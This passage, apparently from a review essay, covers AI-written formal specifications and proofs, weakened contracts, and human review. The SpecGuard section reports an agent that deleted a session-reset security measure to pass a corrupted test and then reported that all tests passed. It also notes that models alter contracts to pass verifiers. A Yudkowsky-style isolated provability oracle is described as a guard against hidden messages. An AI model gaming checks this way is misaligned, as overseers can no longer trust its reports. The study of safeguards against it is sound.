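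CLEVER's problems come from HumanEval, a public set of short Python exercises. Each asks for a single function with a familiar purpose, and a model may have seen it in training. High scores show that agents can specify and verify such functions, but agents can prove most of these statements as given, so they rarely have much to gain from an easier one. The results provide little evidence about what an agent does after a day of failed attempts to prove something about a large system.

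### A pipeline that edits contracts

*SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes contracts on purpose. GPT-5.5 reads a task in ordinary language and writes a contract, then a Dafny program. If verification fails, the system chooses the next prompt based on the type of error. If the error is about a loop invariant, it asks for better invariants. If the message is "postcondition might not hold", it asks the model to change only the preconditions and postconditions and leave the code alone.

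Liu and colleagues call this step strengthening the specification, but a stronger postcondition usually won't help a verifier that couldn't prove the original. The main exception is a function that the program itself calls, such as a recursive one, because the proof can use the stronger contract at each call. Otherwise, changing the contract helps only if the precondition excludes more inputs or the postcondition requires less of the output, and either change weakens the guarantee.

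In one of the paper's examples, the task is to multiply a non-negative number x by 10. The first program has no contract, and the repair adds the precondition that x is at least 0 and the postcondition that the result is 10 times x. Both conditions come from the task, so the change is legitimate.

A bug can also cause the same error message. Suppose an absolute value function returns x unchanged. Dafny cannot prove that the result is never negative, so SkillForge would keep the code and ask for a new contract. Requiring x to be at least 0 would make the proof succeed. The prompt tells the model to respect the original description, which does not restrict x, but the step counts as successful as soon as the program verifies.

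SkillForge verified 91.6% of 178 programs, and 86.5% were also equivalent to a reference, so about nine verified programs were not equivalent. This 5.1-point gap is smaller than that of any of the ten other methods compared, so the contract edits did not obviously widen it. The edits helped verification, since removing that step lowered the rate to 85.4%.

Changing a contract after a failed proof is an honest repair if there is a reason for the change other than the failure, and if the people who rely on the contract learn of it. The reason may come from the task description, as with the non-negative number, or from the hardware, as with some of seL4's limits. SkillForge gives the model the description but does not ask a person to approve the new contract. In the experiment, the reference solutions could expose a bad edit afterwards, but someone who wants a new program has no reference solution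 to check against.

### Safeguards and what gets past them

The simplest protection is to lock the statement. Tan's reward compared the contracts with the originals, and Lean's comparator does the same for theorems and their definitions. Fan and colleagues also checked whether models had altered a function's code or contract, because a model that did so might have proved a different and possibly trivial property. Some models in LiveFMBench did make such alterations. But locking a weak contract does not improve it, as the cowbell task shows. Locking also prevents legitimate repairs unless the prover can report a problem and ask for a change.

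Tests can expose a contract that is too weak by checking whether it rejects wrong answers. The cowbell contract would fail because it accepts every number from 0 up. But tests expose only the faults they cover. When Agarwal and colleagues added more and more varied tests, the models' measured success steadily fell, and test cases from competitors exposed faults that the official tests had missed. The method also needs a specification that a computer can run and a supply of known right and wrong answers, which a new operating system kernel lacks.

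A tool can detect vacuous hypotheses by searching for values that satisfy them or trying to derive a contradiction from them. Searching for a natural number x with 3^x = 5 would have exposed Kimina's theorem as vacuous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses checks for vacuous statements and counterexamples to find defects in Lean benchmarks, but warns that finding many defects requires understanding what the statement should mean. For example, a theorem about arrays with at most one entry passes the vacuity check because such arrays exist.

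The instructions for *AIProver* (2026), an agent that formalizes research mathematics, contain another warning sign. If Lean's automation proves a statement without help, the statement has probably lost some of the original theorem's content, because real theorems are almost never that easy. This warning is less useful for software, where solvers prove many good contracts automatically. The agent should also stop after writing a faithful statement if the input contains no proof, which removes the incentive to make the statement provable.

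A second model can restate the task independently, and a prover can then try to show that the two versions are equivalent. Both versions may contain the same mistake, and CLEVER shows that two reasonable versions may differ. CLEVER's equivalence theorem states that every program satisfies one specification exactly when it satisfies the other, so it also holds when no program can satisfy either. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Requiring a program that provably meets each specification would rule out such cases.

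Asking a model to judge the translation is easier, but its rejections become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of the time on both good and bad translations. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 of those and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of those and 99 good ones, so 8% of its rejections are right. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found for the two newest models.

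Another safeguard is to prove that a task is impossible before an agent starts it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) studies coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. Agents often cheat on such tasks instead of reporting the contradiction. In one case, the description asked for a security measure that resets a user's session identifier, but a corrupted test could not pass with it in place. The agent deleted the measure and reported that all tests passed.

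SpecGuard has a model write an executable Lean specification from the description and the code, without access to the tests. The model then translates the tests separately and connects them to the specification. Lean checks whether the specification fails any of the translated tests. If it does, and the translations are faithful, no program can satisfy both the description and the tests.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard produced a Lean proof of the conflict for 51.1% of the tasks and wrongly found no conflict in 8.1%. When the same model judged the tasks directly, it missed 39.8% of the conflicts. SpecGuard raised more false alarms on the unaltered tasks (6.0% compared with 2.3%) and often reached no conclusion.

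The Lean proofs depend on the translations, so a valid proof can still be about the wrong statement. In an audit of 60 formalizations behind proved conflicts, 52 were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. Of 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% arose when the model connected the tests to the specification, and none arose in Lean's proof checking. Of 22 genuine conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard found nine, eight of them with a Lean proof, and was inconclusive on twelve. On 187 small problems, by contrast, 180 of its specifications were provably equivalent to human-written ones.

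SpecGuard checks for tasks whose specifications are too strong for any program to satisfy. The cowbell contract was too weak, so many programs satisfy it and the task can't be proved impossible.

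## Four ways to divide the work between people and an AI prover

An AI prover can weaken only the statements it is allowed to write, so the safeguards a project needs depend on who writes what. There are four main ways to divide the work. People can write the top-level specification and leave the rest to the prover. A tool can derive the specification from something that already exists. People can keep control of the design and a few important invariants as well as the specification. Or an AI system can draft the specification too, and people approve the intent behind it.

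### People fix the statement

In the strictest arrangement, people write the top-level specification, and the prover cannot change it. The prover invents every invariant, lemma and intermediate model, and returns either a checked proof or nothing. The Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked this way, starting from a single line of Lean.

Shan Lu, of Microsoft and the University of Chicago, leads a group that has tried the same with software. wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, notes on a talk by Lu, describes two of the group's systems, both for Verus. AutoVerus drafts several proofs for a small program, refines them, and repairs what the verifier rejects. Its benchmark has 150 tasks, about half of them basic programming exercises. VeruSAGE is an agent for code from large systems. Its benchmark has 849 tasks from published projects, including 361 from two operating system kernels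 and 118 from IronKV, a key-value store.

People had already written the specifications for all 849 tasks, so the agent wrote only the proofs. wal.sh concludes that the agent can do this if it uses a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was capable enough, but cheaper models such as o4-mini were not. Both models are now old. To give a small model some of the same ability, Lu's group generated about 6.9 million verified Rust programs as training data, each with a specification and a proof.

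The result doesn't extend to specifications. wal.sh points out that if an agent had also written the specifications and nobody had validated them, the proofs would not establish that the software is correct. Human authors make mistakes in specifications too. The server specification in IronFleet, the project IronKV descends from, failed to require that repeated requests run only once.

A benchmark of this kind also makes failure look simpler than it is, because people had already proved its statements, so there was always a chance that another attempt would succeed. In a new project, many statements are false at first. A prover that is only allowed to return a proof or nothing will keep trying to prove them, as the agents at Category Labs did for days.

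An older proposal uses this arrangement as a safety measure. On Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle", named after the standard axioms of set theory. A powerful, untrusted AI system runs in isolation and submits proofs to a checker. The people outside learn only that their theorem has a proof. They don't read the proof, because a hostile AI could hide a message in a long text. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be safe, but did not see how anyone could use it to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

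One modest use would be verifying existing software. People who already have a program only need to know that their theorem about it is true. If the AI system also wrote the program, they would have to let the program out of isolation too, and much more could be hidden in a program than in a "yes" answer. The theorem would rule out only behavior that the specification forbids.

The oracle is much less useful when it finds no proof. The theorem may be false, it may be true but impossible to prove from the axioms, or the search may have needed more time. People can't tell from the failure which part of the statement to change.

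People can learn more by asking further questions. The summing loop with 8-bit numbers breaks its contract when the sum exceeds 255, so they can ask for a proof that some array of two entries gives a wrong result, and the prover will find a proof. They can then ask whether such an array exists with a first entry of at least 128, and continue until they have fixed all 16 binary digits of the two entries. For each digit, at least one of the two possible values has an easy proof, so 32 questions are enough to find an example such as [200, 100]. People still have to choose the repair. For an operating system, a counterexample might be a long series of steps, and finding it this way would take far longer.

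Letting an AI prover explain its failure saves all this effort, but people then act on something no checker has approved. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the program on it, but advice about the repair is riskier. If the prover recommends limiting the sum to 255 because the proof then succeeds, anyone who follows the advice without further thought has let the prover write part of the specification. If the system is hostile, free text would also reopen the channel that the isolation was supposed to close.

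A compromise is to allow only messages that a program can check, such as proofs, counterexamples, and proofs that the specification contradicts itself. SpecGuard's proofs that a coding task is impossible are of this kind, although they depend on a model's translation of the task.

### A tool derives the statement

Writing a specification takes time, and few programs have one, but many have tests. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used tests to obtain specifications for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic says it did this because AI systems now find and exploit bugs so easily that standard defenses are no longer sufficient.

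The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. A fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library. Its author has already decided which of the library's functions to call and how. To turn the test into a theorem, a tool only has to replace the inputs tried so far with all inputs. In outline, the theorem is:

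```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled test program, run on x
    in a model of a RISC-V machine and Linux,
    exits normally
```

RISC-V is a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 fuzz tests across the 123 libraries. A normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions.

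Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. They total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed some 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Compiled code lacks the source code's types and variable names, so a loop invariant has to describe the contents of registers and memory addresses. The prover has to find these invariants, while the specification stays almost the same from one program to the next.

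Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude had to patch such bugs before any proof could succeed. These failed proofs were easier to act on than the one for the summing loop. Few people want a library to overflow a buffer, so the code has to change, not the theorem. The theorem then covers only the patched version.

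OpenNET lists further limits. The proofs do not cover errors caused by concurrent threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. They also do not cover code compiled for other processors, because a compiler produces different instructions for each one and compilers have bugs.

Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), which appeared eight days after Anthropic's announcement, presents a checked proof by the security company Zellic and its partner V12. The proof is about a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process, including the standard C library built into it. Leip believes it is the first of its kind. Zellic and V12 want to develop a method that others can reuse, with frontier models working under expert guidance.

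A proof about compiled code has a smaller trusted statement than one about source code, since it needs neither a correct compiler nor a separate model of each programming language. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, still considers that statement very large, because people have to trust models of the processor and of how Linux runs a process. Keles would also like people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead state which properties of a program they have verified.

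The 123 libraries show why that would help. A library satisfies a no-crash theorem if it returns any answer, even a wrong one. If the summing loop with 8-bit numbers were in such a library, it would return 44 for [200, 100] and still satisfy the theorem. If the fuzz test asserted that the result equals a sum computed with larger numbers, the assertion would fail and expose the error. The theorem is therefore only as strong as the test's assertions, and it covers only the functions the test calls.

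The same project produced two results that needed more than fuzz tests. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, which describes the format. RFC 1950 is written in English, so no tool could derive the theorem from it as directly as from a fuzz test. Claude also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and proved with Verus that it follows CPython's behavior. CPython is the standard implementation of Python.

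The project tested whether the verified interpreter behaved like CPython by running both on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two interpreters agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET. Because the verified interpreter provably meets its specification, these runs also test the specification. If the specification had described Python wrongly in some common situation, the two interpreters would have disagreed much more often.

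An existing program can also supply a complete specification for its translation. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how AI models translated all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. The tool rocq-dove read each original and generated the theorem that its translation had to satisfy. An agent then wrote the Lean version, another tool imported it into Rocq, and the agent proved in Rocq that the two versions matched.

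The hard part was defining "matched". Rocq does not treat two copies of the same data type in different files as equal, so strict equality would reject good translations. For data types, rocq-dove instead requires a way to convert values in both directions without losing anything. This test is too lenient for statements, because any two true statements would pass it. "1 = 1" would be accepted as a translation of "2 = 2", and "true" as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The tool therefore compares how the two statements are built, part by part.

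If people had overlooked this problem, all 1,276 theorems could have been too weak. A generator deserves more careful review than any single specification, but one review covers everything it produces. Theorem argues that the amount of human work therefore stays constant, no matter how many programs the models translate.

The models completed 1,237 translations, or 97%, without help. The other 39 included six very difficult statements that held up the rest. People solved these six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33. Theorem estimates that people would have needed three months to translate everything by hand and another two and a half person-years to prove the translations correct. The claimed 350-fold speed-up is based on this estimate. The proofs are about 215,000 lines long, for 6,000 lines of Rocq statements and 25,000 lines of Lean.

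In lf-lean, the generator also supplied many of the intermediate specifications. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, some on as many as 61. Models that attempted more than nine dependencies at once never succeeded, so Theorem gave them each dependency already translated and verified, and they only had to handle the new statement. The generated theorem about one translation served as a lemma for the next. The models still had to invent any intermediate specifications they needed within each proof.

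This method suits any change that should leave a program's behavior alone, such as translation, optimization or reorganizing the code. The old program serves as the specification, bugs included. Theorem also argues that much of the work on new features consists of transformations that preserve existing behavior. That is harder to accept. For example, when Category Labs considered letting users choose their own reserve on the Monad blockchain, the existing program did not specify which transactions the new rule should allow.

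A tool can thus derive the requirement that a program not crash from a model of the machine, the requirement that it give the same results as before from an older program, and particular assertions from tests. But people have to decide who may see which data, so a tool cannot derive a confidentiality policy from a program that has none. Keles adds that correctness becomes harder to define the closer software comes to its users. Mathematics can describe a database's simple interface, but a screen layout depends on taste and on what users ask for.

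### People keep the design and a few invariants

A person can also stay involved while the proof is under way. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, is an early account of working this way with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which was then new. The author found the agent surprisingly good at interactive theorem proving. It could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a "project manager" to guide it, and the author took on that role.

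Agents have improved since then. If they can write all the proofs for an OCaml garbage collector in Microsoft's F\* and Pulse, a manager no longer has to help with individual steps. The manager is more useful deciding what the parts of the system should guarantee one another and giving the agent the invariants that express those decisions.

In the lock server, for example, the main design decision is that the lock belongs to the client at the head of the queue. A person could write the invariant that a client whose flag is true is at the head, and leave the conditions on grant and release messages to the agent. A bound such as "i is between 0 and n" needs even less human attention, because it involves no design decision.

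This division is most useful when a proof fails because of the design. Suppose the agent discovers that the network may deliver a release message twice. It can add sequence numbers or assume that the network never repeats a message. The assumption requires no new code, so an agent working alone might choose it. Someone who knows the network can tell whether the assumption is realistic.

A person who supplies invariants can also get them wrong, as Spiwack did with the SAT solver, and the agent then wastes time on a proof that cannot succeed. Even a correct invariant may restrict the program more than necessary. In the example with x and y, a person might insist on the readable invariant 5x + 3y = 300. If a programmer later has each round add 4 to x instead of 3, this invariant becomes false, although x still ends up greater than y. The weaker invariant, that either x is positive or x is 0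 and y is 100, remains true. A person who chooses an invariant therefore also limits how the code can change later, which is sensible for the lock server's queue but probably not for the exact relation between x and y.

Evidence for this arrangement is weaker than for the others because it comes mostly from experts describing their own projects. Much of the success may be due to the manager's skill. lf-lean provides some measured evidence that people can help where models are stuck. People spent 15 hours on six statements, 0.5% of the total, and this made 33 other statements accessible to the models. But those people solved the hard cases themselves, whereas a project manager would try to guide the agent to solve them.

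### The AI drafts and people approve

Most programmers have never written a formal specification, so the natural next step is to have an AI system draft one from their own description. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research that does this. PDD stands for proof-driven development.

PDD Kit runs inside Chopin, GitHub Next's planning tool for teams that use coding agents. It reads the existing code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a document called an intent artifact, which at least two people have to approve. The system turns whatever it can formalize into Verus contracts and proves that the agent's code meets them. It uses tests for the rest, such as third-party cryptography. A language model also looks for gaps between the intent and the result, and any it finds go back to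 the coding agent.

If the specification contradicts itself, PDD Kit returns the contradiction to the team, who decide how to resolve it. This is better than staying silent or making a repair that nobody sees. However, a specification can be too weak without contradicting anything.

Lavaee and colleagues call this problem vibe verification. A model that writes its own specification tends to choose invariants that pass the verifier but rule out almost nothing. In their view, a passing result on a wrong specification is worse than no result because it looks like assurance. The remedy is to settle the intended behavior with people before the proving starts.

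Their example of an intent is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is a digital pass. A simple formal version might be:

```
postcondition: if the new token has admin rights,
               then the account has admin rights
```

A procedure that never issues admin tokens satisfies this contract. The contract also leaves open what happens to a token when its account loses its admin rights. The English sentence has the same gap, so two reviewers might both approve it while expecting different behavior. A good question from PDD Kit could reveal the gap before anyone writes code.

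However, the proof is about the contract, not the sentence. Lavaee and colleagues promise that users need no background in formal methods, so many reviewers will be unable to judge the contract themselves and will have to rely on the translation. PDD Kit's review for gaps may catch a bad translation, but a language model carries out that review too. Measuring how often a bad contract gets through would be worthwhile. Lavaee and colleagues describe their comparison of today's long code reviews with PDD Kit's short ones as illustrative, not measured.

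A drafting system may also make important decisions without reporting them. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether memory can run out, which operations happen in a single step, and whether a function that the queue calls may call the queue again. If the AI system decides, its choices end up in the formal model, where few reviewers will look for them. PDD Kit's questions can reveal these choices, provided they are the right questions.

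*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. An agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Once the specifications were approved, a team of autonomous agents wrote the proofs, and the system accepted only proofs that Lean's kernel had checked against the approved version. People could therefore work closely with the drafting agent on the specifications, while the proving agents could not change them.

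The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The proofs connect these properties to the compiled code for AArch64, a 64-bit instruction set for Arm processors. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the proofs as the first to link such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. They verified a test binary for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole libsignal library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out.

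The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and instruction set definitions. People can therefore leave more than 99% of the text unread. But 26,000 lines is still nearly 19 times the length of the mC2 kernel's system call specification and hardware model combined. The instruction set definitions can be used for other programs too, so other projects could share the work of reviewing them. The security specifications apply only to Signal, and an agent drafted them, so their reviewers have to judge both the cryptography and the Lean code.

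Some projects replace human approval with a second agent. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean, line by line. Agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counts as finished only when an agent that did not write the translation has checked and accepted the work.

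By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the CPython code that has anything to check. The Lean files contained 18,898 theorems and lemmas. One copied function computes how many numbers are in a range, such as 3 for the range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 4. The C code asserts that the step is not 0, and every proof about the Lean copy assumes this, so the guarantee applies only if other code never calls the function with a step of 0.

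Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. A faithful copy also reproduces CPython's mistakes, and someone still has to decide which behaviors are mistakes. The work nevertheless led to 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

Tolmach and Klaus discuss a similar case, in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize the company's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but don't accept that it establishes whether the code is correct.

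A bug report does not depend on the specification that led to it. If an agent misunderstands the code and reports a crash, a programmer can run the program and see whether it crashes. There is no such test for a misunderstanding behind a theorem, because the theorem claims that something never happens on any input. Keles therefore trusts a bug report more than an announcement that someone has verified a system. When an AI system writes the model, the specification and the proof, people can immediately use the bugs it finds, but they should review the statements of its theorems before relying on them.

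These arrangements can be combined. AlphaProof Code, for example, drafts a specification with people and then locks it for the provers. The table compares each arrangement on its own.

| Arrangement | Top-level specification | Intermediate specifications | After a failed proof | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fix the statement | people write it | AI prover | people have to find the cause, unless the prover may explain | Fermat's Last Theorem; Verus tasks with human specifications |
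| A tool derives the statement | a generator that people review once | AI prover, partly the generator in lf-lean | usually the code or the translation changes | 239 no-crash theorems; 1,276 translations, 97% without help |
| People keep the design | people write it | people choose a few, the AI prover the rest | a person decides whether to change the design | mostly experts' accounts of their own projects, such as Galois |
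| The AI drafts, people approve | AI system, with human approval | AI prover | in PDD Kit, contradictions return to the team as decisions | proofs for a Signal test binary; PDD Kit is a prototype |
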